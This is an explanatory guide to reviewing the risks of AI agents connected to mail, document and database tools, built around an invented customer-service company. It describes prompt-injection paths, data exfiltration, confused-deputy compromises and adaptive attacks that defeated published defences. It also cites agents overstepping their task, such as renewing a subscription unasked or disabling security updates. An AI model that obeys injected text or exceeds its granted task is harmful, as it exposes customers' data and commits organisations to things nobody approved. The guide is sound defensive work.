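# Reviewing the risks of AI agents and staff using connected tools, before and after approval

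## What a risk review of connected AI tools has to judge

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file, changing a customer record or sending a message. Organisations now connect agents to the systems their staff work in. In a risk review, people judge beforehand what could go wrong. The review usually ends in an approval record, a document or system entry stating what the organisation allows, for whom, for what purpose and on what conditions. Some time later, people carry out a usage review, going through logs and other traces to find out what the agent and the staff actually do with the tools.

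Both jobs are harder than they look. What the agent can do depends on accounts, packaged links and settings, which are often spread over several administration screens. Anyone can write "drafting replies" on a form without changing any of these.

### How an agent works with tools

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program offers it tools and carries out the calls it writes. Each tool is a single function, such as "search mailbox" or "update customer record", and the program gives the model the tool's name, a description and the inputs it expects. To handle a request, the model picks a tool and writes a call, such as a mailbox search for a customer's name. The program passes the call to the mail system, where it runs under either the employee's own account or one that many people share. The program then adds the result to the model's input, and the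 cycle repeats until the model produces an answer, stops to ask a question, or is interrupted by somebody. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, says the field has no agreed definition of an agent, but cites software developer Simon Willison's definition of one as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

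An agent chooses its tool calls as it runs, so a reviewer cannot determine their sequence from the code as with conventional software. The results of those calls also become input to the agent, so an email from a stranger ends up alongside the employee's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

Many of these connections follow an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported in July that its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The standard is plainly in wide use, though downloads don't show how many agents are running. Its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes the loop above: the program requests a list of tools from a server, the model selects one, and the program calls it and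 returns the result. The server may change the list over time. The model also receives error messages so that it can correct a failed call, such as one with a date in the wrong format, and try again. This becomes a concern when the call was blocked on purpose, because the model may still try to make it work.

The MCP specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that programs ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. It leaves each product free to choose how people interact with the tools. The host, the application that runs the whole arrangement, is responsible for enforcing the security boundaries, according to the architecture page of Model Context Protocol (2026). A reviewer who knows only that a product uses MCP therefore knows how its parts exchange messages, but not whether anyone gets a chance to refuse a call.

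Staff usually encounter MCP through connectors. A connector is a packaged link between an AI product and another system, and it usually exposes several tools. A mail connector, for example, might offer tools for searching, reading, drafting, sending and deleting mail. Some tools only read, while action tools change something outside the agent. Anthropic's guide to connectors explains that Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, so Claude can't open a file that the employee can't open. A custom connector with a shared credential can instead reach whatever that credential reaches, which may be more than any one employee could open alone. An agent's effective access is everything it can reach and change through its tools and the accounts it acts under.

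"Permission" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In a mail system or a database, it is a right, such as an account's right to read a folder. In ChatGPT, it is a setting that determines when the product asks for confirmation. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels, from "Always ask", through reading without asking and taking low-risk actions without asking, up to "Allow all actions". In Claude, an administrator can similarly mark a tool as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without asking a person to confirm each action. Turning it off in ChatGPT makes the product ask again but does not change the account's rights. OpenAI warns that changing an app permission does not revoke access already granted.

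### Approved, granted, used, needed

In an invented example, a company has 120 customer-service staff who answer 900 emails a day. It gives them an AI assistant connected to a shared mailbox, a document drive and a customer database. The company has approved the assistant for "drafting replies", provided staff read each draft before it goes out.

For any action this assistant might take, a reviewer can now ask four separate questions. Did the company approve it? Did an administrator grant it, in the sense that accounts and settings make it technically possible? Does anybody use it? Does the task need it? Reviews go wrong when an answer to one of these stands in for an answer to another. Suppose that a few weeks after the launch the invented company looks like this:

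| Action in the invented example | Approved | Granted | Used | Needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read an incoming email and draft a reply | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Look up the customer's order in the database | unclear | yes | yes | yes |
| Send a reply that nobody has read | no | yes | by some staff | no |
| Change the customer's record | no | yes | no | no |
| Check a parcel with the delivery firm | unclear | not by the company | yes, through a tool staff added themselves | yes |

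The top row is the deployment everyone had in mind at the approval meeting. The order lookup is less clear, because "drafting replies" doesn't specify which records it covers. Answering a complaint about a late order requires looking up the order, but it is unclear whether the approvers were also thinking of payment history and old complaints.

Unread sending is out-of-scope use, that is, use outside the purpose, data, tools or conditions in the approval record, whether or not it was technically permitted. It became possible because the mail connector came with a sending tool and no one switched it off. That would have been a small job: Anthropic gives, as a common use of its action restrictions, letting Claude search and summarise email while preventing it from sending any. It would also have been worth the trouble. When Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents,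 it classed only 0.8% of the actions as apparently irreversible, and its example of such an action was an email to a customer. (Claude did the classifying, from limited context, so the figure is rough.)

Changing customer records is the row reviewers are most likely to miss. No one does it, so a review of past use alone would not find it, but an attacker or a mistaken agent could still use the permission. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats this as a routine design fault. Its examples include an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

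The parcels case shows the opposite error. The task needs something the company did not provide, and staff found their own way to get it. Products can make this easy. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* describes tools that people add to their own Claude accounts and can then use for requests in shared Slack channels. On Anthropic's Team plan the feature is on for every organisation, "with nothing for an admin to set up". Claude asks the employee before it starts using the tools in a channel, but the employee's consent does not mean the organisation has approved them. A reviewer who compares the approval record only with the connectors that administrators installed will miss the tools that staff added themselves.

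An organisation can also approve an action in ChatGPT without granting the Microsoft permission it needs. Some ChatGPT actions in Outlook and other Microsoft apps require a grant in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access rights. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* states that a recorded approval in ChatGPT does not replace that grant. The label "Approved" on the permissions screen means that the permission was part of the last approval procedure completed through ChatGPT. It does not show whether a Microsoft administrator has since withdrawn the grant. Granting a permission in Entra also does not switch on the corresponding action in ChatGPT.

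An agent can stay within correctly set accounts and limits and still do something nobody approved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. Even if the vendor is permitted and the amount is within the limit, the renewal is outside the task, because it commits the company to a contract and nobody asked the agent to do that. The invented assistant could do something similar without any action tool, by drafting a courteous reply that promises a refund. It is approved to draft replies but not to promise money, and only the person reading the draft can stop the promise from being sent.

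To compare deployments, the same guide proposes asking about the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. In the invented company, the assistant cannot email a customer on its own if staff really do read every draft, but it can once someone lets it send drafts unread. The approval record has the same wording in both cases. A check on sending also doesn't remove every risk, because the assistant has already read the customer's data by then. OpenAI points out that approving the send does not undo a sensitive read or prevent disclosure by another permitted path.

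### Who reviews, and what can cause harm

Different people have the knowledge needed to fill in such a table. Security staff ask which accounts the agent acts under and how an outsider could abuse them. Privacy staff ask whose personal data the agent reads and where the data go next. A risk team weighs the possible harm and often keeps the approval record. The business owner, who in the invented company would be the head of customer service, knows what the task needs and should answer for the result. The developer or administrator can find out what the accounts and settings allow, though this knowledge may also be split, as OpenAI notes that the administrator of a ChatGPT workspace and the Microsoft Entra administrator may be different people. Staff, their team leaders and whoever can read the logs are the best sources on what happens day to day.

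These roles remain when an organisation buys the agent from a vendor. Even where a provider runs the platform, OpenAI leaves the customer to decide who may use the agent, which data it may reach, how much authority it has and when a person must give approval. In their guidance, the agencies ask organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

The two documents differ on which tasks agents should be given. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would make the invented assistant hard to approve, because a customer database contains sensitive information. OpenAI, which sells agents, considers more demanding uses, with narrow access, independent checks before consequential actions, and expansion as evidence shows that the limits work. Reviewers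 need to know which position their organisation holds, because they can't work it out from details about the connectors.

Whatever the position, reviewers look for harm from attackers, from the agent's own errors or overreach, and from the ordinary habits of staff. Attackers can reach an agent by email. The agencies describe phishing emails with malicious instructions that get an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and a customer-service mailbox is meant to receive email from strangers.

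The agent can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. It may misread a request, invent a fact, or pursue its goal in a way no one wanted. In an example from the agencies' guidance, an agent with the task of maximising a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. In the invented company, the more likely failure is that the assistant confuses two customers with the same surname and puts one's address in the reply to the other. If that happened in one draft in a hundred, there would be nine such errors a day.

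Staff are supposed to catch those nine. The workload looks manageable, since 900 emails among 120 people is between seven and eight drafts each per day, but habit is a bigger worry. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading permission prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. They were writing for Cursor, a coding-tool company with a commercial interest in the claim because it promotes an alternative to such prompts. Usage data give the claim some support. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, newer users turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, and Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise rather than as neglect. That may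 well be right for programmers, who can test and fix the result before release, but it applies poorly to customer email, where staff may not learn of a mistake until the customer replies.

Separating the sources of harm is useful because any of them can cause the same bad outcome. One customer may receive another's address because of a hidden instruction, a mistaken lookup or an employee who has stopped reading drafts, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

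Reviewers begin by listing the tools, accounts and data the agent can reach. They then do threat modelling, which is a structured search for ways to attack or abuse the system, and walk through concrete scenarios of use step by step. They test their expectations by replaying past cases and running a small pilot. Someone makes the approval decision only after these steps, and writes the approval in a form others can check. After launch, reviewers compare actual use with the written approval and reopen the decision if they no longer match.

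## Listing the tools, accounts and data an agent can reach

In the invented company, the head of customer service filled in a request form for the assistant and wrote "email, documents, customer data" under "systems". The form looks complete because there is a connector for each, but the three connectors expose 23 tools, nine of which change something. One saves a draft, which is what she wanted. The others include tools for deleting mail, sharing files with outsiders and overwriting customer records.

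OpenAI warns security teams about this gap: people who approve a familiar service have not thereby approved everything an agent can do in it. To find out what that is, a reviewer makes an inventory with a row for each tool and answers seven questions about it:

1. What is the tool's name, and which connector does it belong to?
2. Whose account does it act under?
3. What data can it reach through that account?
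4. What can it change?
5. Can anyone undo the change?
6. Who can add tools to the connector, or alter this one?
7. What do the logs record when the agent uses it?

Tool names should come from the running system, since a vendor's product page may leave some out. For a connector built on MCP, a program can send the server a "tools/list" request. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the reply gives each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and may include annotations, which are labels about how the tool behaves. The specification also recommends that applications show which tools they offer the model, so a reviewer who can't send requests may find the list on a screen.

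Model Context Protocol has four main labels, for tools that only read, tools that destroy something, tools that are safe to call twice and tools that deal with the outside world. Whoever wrote the server also wrote the labels, and programs must treat them as untrusted by default. In an example from the project's blog, a program might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server labels read-only, and ask for confirmation if the label is "destructive" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool that deletes data is wrongly labelled read-only, the employee may never be asked to confirm. Copying the labels into the inventory would save time, but trying the tool on a dummy record is safer.

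None of the four labels covers whether anyone can undo a change. For example, sending an email destroys nothing, but nobody can take it back. The reviewer has to ask whoever runs the mail system or the database which actions can be undone. The reviewer should also ask about tools that only read data because, as OpenAI notes, an organisation can't always undo a disclosure.

An agent can gain new tools after its review. A vendor may add a tool that writes data to a connector that could only read it, and OpenAI advises blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. An MCP server can notify programs when its tool list changes, but not every server offers this. Administrators can add connectors, and in some products staff can too, as with the personal connectors in Claude. The inventory should name everyone who can add connectors.

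OpenAI's minimum for logs includes the person who started the task, the agent, the action and its destination, any approval, and the result. If 120 people's requests reach a database through one shared account, the database's own log may show only that account, and the reviewer needs a second log to find out who made each request.

### How an employee's rights become the agent's

Programs reach mail, files and groups in Microsoft 365 through an interface called Microsoft Graph, for which Microsoft documents two types of permission. A delegated permission lets a program act on behalf of a signed-in person, while an application permission lets it act as itself, with nobody signed in.

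Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives an example in which Alice uses an app to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. The service checks whether the app has permission to read files on Alice's behalf and whether Alice herself may read this file. If either check fails, the app can't open the file. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the app's resulting access as the intersection of what the user may do and what the application may do.

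An agent also needs a tool for the job. Write *T* for what its tools can do, *G* for what the organisation has granted the program, and *U* for what the employee may do. The agent's effective access when it works for that employee is then

*E* = *T* ∩ *G* ∩ *U*,

that is, only what lies in all three. For the whole deployment, the reviewer has to take everything that lies in *E* for at least one employee. A single team leader with wide rights therefore enlarges it.

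Most people can open far more than they ever do, so an agent limited to an employee's access can still reach data the employee never uses. In an example from Microsoft, a program holds the delegated permission "Files.Read.All" for a user called Tom. It can read the files Tom created, files that colleagues shared with him directly, and files he can open through a team or group. Tom may have forgotten many of these files, but an agent searching for "refund" may find them in seconds.

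The formula for an application permission does not include *U*, so "Files.Read.All" covers every file in the organisation, even though the permission's name is the same. A reviewer who copies only the name into the inventory leaves out the most important part, which is the kind of permission.

Microsoft Graph permission names combine a resource, an operation and a constraint, but they can still be misleading. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Understanding How Graph Permissions for Groups Work* (2026) gives the example of the delegated permission "Group.Read.All", which opens the contents of every group the signed-in user belongs to, although its name suggests permission only to look up groups. Sometimes the program needs only the narrower "GroupMember.Read.All". A connector name such as "email" is even vaguer, because nobody can tell from it which mailboxes the agent can reach or whether it can send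 messages.

The list of Graph permissions may not show everything a program can access, because the program can also hold rights through an administrative role or as the owner of a resource. Employees may be able to give a program delegated access to their own data, depending on the organisation's policy, but only an administrator can grant application permissions. Microsoft blocks some high-risk permissions altogether for agents that have their own agent identity in Entra, so it is worth recording whether the agent has one.

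### The 23 tools in the invented company

The reviewer in the invented company asks the administrator for the tool lists and the accounts, and gets this:

| Connector (invented) | Acts under | Tools that only read | Tools that change something |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail | each employee's own account | 5: search mail, read message, open attachment, list folders, look up contact | 4: save draft, send, delete, create forwarding rule |
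| Documents | each employee's own account | 4: search files, open file, list folders, read comments | 3: create file, edit file, share by link |
| Customer database | one shared account | 5: find customer, read orders, read payments, read complaints, list customers by postcode | 2: update record, merge two records |

"Email" on the form meant the shared customer-service mailbox, but the connector uses each employee's own account, so the assistant can also read that employee's personal work mail. "Documents" includes a folder of salary tables that someone in personnel once opened to all staff. The database is a bigger problem because its shared account can read every customer's record, including some that only the fraud team may normally open. An ordinary employee can therefore use the assistant to see records they couldn't open directly in the database.

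Among the nine tools that change something, a mistake with some would do much more harm than with others. A deleted message stays in the bin for 30 days, and an edited file keeps its earlier version. The database keeps no earlier version of an overwritten record, and separating two merged customer records takes several days and the vendor's help. An employee can remove a forwarding rule in a minute but can't recall mail that has already been forwarded.

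Drafting replies needs only one of the nine tools, "save draft". An administrator could switch off the other eight without affecting the task, even before considering attackers. Whether the remaining tools are safe together is a question for threat modelling, since harmless-looking tools can be dangerous in combination.

### Perception, reasoning and action

A reviewer can go through 23 tools by hand, but sorting them first helps when there are hundreds. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, offers a scheme that grew out of a workshop with about 140 experts. Perception tools let a model observe something, such as a database or the results of a web search. Reasoning tools help it plan, calculate or remember. Action tools affect the world outside the model.

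Checking only the action tools would be a mistake. In the invented company, text from strangers reaches the assistant through "read message", which is a perception tool. A second NIST scheme covers this risk by sorting tools by whether they only read, write within limits or write freely, and separately by whether they work in a trusted environment. A research agent that reads the open web counts as read-only but untrusted.

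Some tools are narrow and work in one constrained environment, while others are general-purpose, such as one that controls a web browser or runs any code the model writes. The reviewer can fill in the row for a narrow tool like "update customer record" in a few minutes. It is harder to state briefly what a browser can change, because *T* hardly limits anything, so the reviewer has to list the sites and accounts the browser is signed in to and rely on the limits those sites and accounts impose.

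In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) applied both distinctions to publicly available MCP tools. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gathered 73,338 candidate servers from the code-sharing site GitHub, the MCP registry Smithery and two popular server lists. Removing duplicates, entries with no GitHub stars and entries that weren't usable servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the tools. Human validators who labelled samples themselves agreed with the model in 81% of cases on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, but in only 72% on whether it was narrow or general-purpose.

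Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on the two main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. By this measure, action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The share of general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%, and nearly all downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act, such as browser control. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, so people were installing them disproportionately often.

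Still, downloads measure how often a server is installed, not how often its tools are called. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If the invented mail connector were among them, installing it once would count as five uses of reading tools and four uses of action tools, even if the agent only ever searched. Just 13 servers accounted for 79% of the JavaScript downloads, so a few wrong labels could change the totals. The count also leaves out ready-made connectors that people add inside a chatbot, which is how many office workers would get theirs. Stein accepts that the data may mostly reflect what developers try out.

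The 65% is decent evidence that developers increasingly give agents the means to act, but it is a poor measure of how often agents do so. The study's count of servers may be more useful to a reviewer because it doesn't depend on downloads. Of the 19,388 servers, 11,174 had at least one action tool, so a public MCP server probably has one.

Stein also compared this method with other ways in which governments could monitor the use of agents:

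| Way of monitoring | Early signs | Wide coverage | Precise about who uses agents | Covers high-stakes use | Efficient and available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public agent tools | yes | partly | no | partly | yes |
| News, job adverts and websites | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Interviews and surveys of regulated companies | no | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Usage data from AI providers | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly |

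A company is better placed to review its own agents than a government is, because it can read its own logs and talk to its own staff. It still faces a similar trade-off, since it can check the tool list before anyone has used the agent but can't tell from the list what people will do with the agent.

### Comparing two versions of the inventory

An inventory in a document goes out of date without anyone noticing. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes one that a program can check. It is named after the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, and adds what an agent may do. Its fields cover the agent's owner and purpose, the model, the prompts, and each tool with its source, permissions, side effects and risk level. They also cover memory and data sources, the software that runs the agent, the agent's autonomy and approval rules, delegation to other agents,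 the logs, and the origin of the record itself. Whoever fills it in can mark a field as unknown or not applicable.

Because each answer sits in a fixed field, a program can compare two versions of the inventory and report changes such as a new tool, a wider permission or a removed approval step. If the vendor of the invented mail connector added a "schedule sending" tool in an update, the request form would still read "email, documents, customer data", but comparing the inventories would show a new tool that can contact outsiders and has no approval rule. Dutta and Moharir call such changes "authority drift" and note that they can happen while the model and the application code stay the same.

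Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in their format, then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or turning off logging. Their program found all 33 changes and identified the type of each correctly. This shows that the software works, but the test was modest because every change altered a field and the program is designed to compare fields. Dutta and Moharir largely acknowledge this by limiting their claim to changes that the format can represent.

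Dutta and Moharir also checked the format against 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. It had the fields a reviewer would need to notice all of the applicable categories, while an ordinary software bill of materials had them for only 10.5%. But they had chosen both the fields and the categories. Their risk score needs the most caution, because it depends heavily on the formula. When they scored the same agents with a second formula, the rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.73), but the two formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. The labels are therefore too inconsistent to use as a pass mark, and Dutta and Moharir recommend the score only for deciding what to look at first.

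They also scored agents' logs on a 100-point scale for whether investigators could use them to reconstruct an incident. Coding agents scored highest, averaging 34.6, while agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21. A reviewer should expect to find gaps under question seven.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar "Agent Bill of Materials" that also includes model weights and fine-tuning data, though only as a concept. If an employee adds a tool and nobody records it, both versions of such a record will omit it, and comparing them will not reveal the addition. Having a program fetch the tool lists from the servers each time is therefore better than relying on manual entries.

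### When to stop

An inventory doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. It could be extended indefinitely, because every shared folder has its own history of who may open it, and even governments' inventories of AI have proved incomplete. Tools that only read data can share a row if they use the same account and data source, which reduces 14 rows to three in the invented company. Each of the nine tools that change something keeps its own row.

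A reviewer can reasonably stop once the rows match the lists fetched from the servers that day, and every tool that changes something has its account and effect recorded, along with whether the effect can be undone. Someone should also have tested the agent under two real accounts, a typical employee's and the most privileged one, by asking it for things it should not find. In the invented company, this test would reveal the salary tables.

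Some answers will still be missing, and whether that matters depends on what the tool could do in the meantime. Suppose the reviewer in the invented company has two unanswered questions. The first is whether the document drive keeps earlier versions of comments, which can wait because the assistant has no tool for changing comments. The second is whether any log connects a database lookup with the employee who asked for it. The reviewer needs to settle this before approval, because the shared account can open every customer's payment history, and without such a log nobody could find out afterwards who had looked.

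## Threat modelling an agent with tools

According to the invented company's inventory, the assistant can read an email from a stranger, open the salary tables and share a file by link. None of these abilities looks alarming on its own. In threat modelling, reviewers look for ways somebody could combine them.

Threat modelling is older than AI agents. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes it through four questions from the security specialist Adam Shostack: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do that well enough? Reviewers apply it to an agent with tools in six steps. They draw how the data flow, mark where trusted and untrusted material meet, and list the threats at each of those points. They then join the threats into an attack path, choose a control that breaks it, and record what an attacker could still do.

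### Drawing the flows

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (such as users), processes (running programs), data stores, and the flows between them. In the invented company, the external entities are employees and people outside the firm. The assistant is the only process, and the stores are the mail system, the document drive and the customer database. Data moves both ways between the assistant and each of the three stores, between the assistant and employees, and between the mail system and both employees and outsiders, which makes 12 flows. A thirteenth runs from the document drive to outsiders, because the assistant has a tool that shares files by link.

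The tool list from the inventory is a better starting point for drawing this than the request form. Someone working from the form would have missed the thirteenth flow, because people don't usually associate drafting replies with shared links.

The reviewer then draws trust boundaries, which mark where data pass between something the organisation controls and something it doesn't. One boundary, at the spam filter, separates outsiders from the mail system. But customers' emails have to get through, and the most important crossing is inside the assistant, where the customer's email joins the employee's request. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a language model can't reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from, because everything reaches it as a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it processes). So the diagram needs a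 boundary inside the assistant, which conventional reviewers would treat as a single trusted program.

Text is untrusted if an outsider could have written it, wherever it is now stored. In the invented company, that includes attachments and the complaints in the customer database, which contain customers' own words. An instruction in a complaint from March could affect a draft written in October. Tool descriptions count as untrusted too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

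### STRIDE, element by element

To list the threats, many reviewers use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft with six categories:

| Category | Meaning | In the invented company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | posing as another person or program | A stranger writes from what looks like a customer's address |
| Tampering | changing data without authority | A stranger's email leads the assistant to overwrite a customer record |
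| Repudiation | being able to deny an action | An employee denies looking up a neighbour's payments, and the log shows only the shared account |
| Information disclosure | obtaining private data | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | making a system unavailable to its users | A flood of very long emails stops the assistant answering anyone |
| Elevation of privilege | gaining access beyond one's rights | An employee reads the fraud team's records through the assistant |

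Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen set out the standard scheme in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. External entities are checked for spoofing and repudiation, flows and stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and processes for all six categories. For the invented assistant, this gives 4 combinations for the two external entities, 6 for the process, 9 for the stores and 39 for the flows, a total of 58. Each combination has its own tree of more specific threats, and the reviewer removes those that the written assumptions rule out. For example, a threat that depends on breaking encryption is irrelevant if the connection has none. Reviewers usually shorten the work by analysing similar elements together.

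STRIDE is good at identifying the risks of the shared database account, which the table lists under both repudiation and elevation of privilege. It is less good at identifying attacks that pass through several components. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes an imagined reviewer checking an office assistant one component at a time. Every component passes, because access to the mailbox requires a login, the program filters retrieved documents, only authorised people can change the model's instructions, and each tool checks permissions. An attack such as EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, could still succeed, because it uses the legitimate functions of each component and doesn't need to break any of them.

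According to Schneider, STRIDE has no category for an attacker's text that stays in the agent's input and influences later decisions, and it treats the steps of a single attack as separate findings. He bases this on his own security reviews, not a controlled comparison, and concedes that a reviewer can find the problem by applying STRIDE to the whole attack path. The six categories are therefore still usable if the reviewer follows the data from one element to the next.

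### What OWASP, ATLAS and MAESTRO add

Newer frameworks help reviewers think of threats that STRIDE doesn't suggest. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists ten risks: hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, weaknesses in the supply chain, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploited human trust, and rogue agents. In the invented company, the entry on human trust is useful because it covers a threat that STRIDE has no category for, a confident, well-written draft that an employee approves without checking. The entry on messages between agents doesn't apply because there is only one agent.

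Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten risks, but none for abused identities, insecure messages, cascading failures or exploited trust. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers with contributing to the list. The list is a fair summary of what specialists worry about, but nobody has counted how often each risk occurs, so its numbering is not a sound basis for a company's priorities.

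MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the American research organisation MITRE, lists attackers' tactics, such as getting a first foothold or taking data out. It also lists the techniques they use for each tactic, with case studies. It is most useful to a reviewer who already has an attack path in mind and wants to know whether a step in it is realistic.

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, divides the technology into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Schneider goes through the layers at the end of a review to find parts that nobody has examined. For the invented assistant, a reviewer who reached "evaluation and observability" would come back to the missing log of who looked up which customer.

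OWASP has also mapped its ten risks to AIUC-1, an externally audited standard for AI agents. Two of the standard's requirements, on preventing unauthorised agent actions and restricting unsafe tool calls, directly address six of the ten. Schneider quotes OWASP's warning that the mapping "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". A company could meet both requirements and still have an open attack path through its own tools. A reviewer with a single afternoon to assess one agent and three connectors should probably trace two or three paths, then check the OWASP list for risks they missed, and leave the other frameworks for larger systems.

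### Why combinations matter more than single tools

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text for it to read that gets it to collect private data and send it out. A single email connector may be enough, because it lets the agent read private correspondence, receive emails from strangers and send messages.

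A route for sending data out is the hardest of these to rule out. If a program loads an image from a web address, or displays a link for somebody to click, the address can carry stolen data. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT and Slack. The vendors mostly responded quickly, usually by blocking the route. They can't do this for a customer who combines one company's mail tool with another's web tool, and Willison advised such customers to avoid the combination entirely.

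One objection is that the trifecta only covers theft. A hostile email might get the invented assistant to merge two customers' records, which does damage although nothing leaves the firm. Willison accepted this a few months later in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he welcomed a broader rule from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of the following properties in one session:

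- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If the task needs all three, the agent must not run without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context, so the agent's input no longer includes anything it read before.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant, and only one of its three solutions suits the invented company. The assistant could read only emails from trusted senders, but customer service has to answer strangers. It could work without private data, but then it couldn't look up an order. That leaves having a person check each message before it goes out, which the invented approval record requires. However, the assistant has A, B and C whenever an employee lets it send a message without checking it.

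Willison, posting as simonw (2025) in a discussion of his article, also objected to Meta's "safe" label for the combination of A and C. An agent with no private data can still do damage if strangers can influence what it changes. Suppose the invented company had a second assistant that read customers' questions and updated a public help page. A hostile question could lead it to publish a false refund policy.

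Another difficulty is that the rule applies to one session at a time, but text can outlast a session. If the hypothetical assistant copies a hostile email into the complaints field, a later session may read it from the company's own database. A reviewer who trusts that database would count only B and C for that session.

The rule also relies heavily on human approval. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning blindly and that some desirable uses, such as agents running in the background, don't suit human approval. It presents the rule as a supplement to giving agents as few permissions as possible, and says the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes.

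There is good evidence against relying on filters to stop hostile instructions. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and kept adjusting their attempts. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally been reported to stop almost every attack. Participants in a competition with 500 entrants and a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12. Current models may resist attacks better than those of a year ago, but a vendor's success rate against a fixed list of attacks is still very weak evidence of how well a defence would hold against somebody who can try again.

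### The confused deputy

Security specialists call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights gets it to act for them. The agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation wants the agent to approve purchases and write to vendors without delay, so it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It checks these permissions once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

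An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation regards as low-risk. Through this tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly. No alert goes off, and the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays discovery.

The mistake was to rate the tool by what it could do alone rather than by how much the agent behind it could do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a related example from customer support. An agent sorts support requests and looks up accounts, and a scheduling component from another vendor receives broad access when the system starts. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the initial permission check for sensitive account functions, and the attacker moves on to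 the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission again at every request would make this much harder.

OpenAI makes the general point that a valid credential may give access to a system but doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorised. In the invented company, the shared database account makes the assistant a confused deputy for every employee, malicious or not. The company could fix this by having the database check each employee's own rights, which puts *U* back into the formula for effective access. This wouldn't stop a hostile email, because the assistant would follow the email's instructions using the employee's rights.

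### Harm when every part works

Reviewers trained on software security tend to look for bugs. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, leaves bugs out on purpose. The analysis assumes that the agent means well but makes mistakes, that attackers can only influence what it reads, and that all the underlying systems work as designed. It describes an agent as

*A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*),

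where *M* is the model, *T* its tools, *E* the environment it runs in and *P* the authority available to it. Risk arises when *P* is larger than the task requires and the excess passes through *T*. Part of *P* is often "ambient authority", rights that the agent has simply because of where it runs, such as passwords stored on the same machine.

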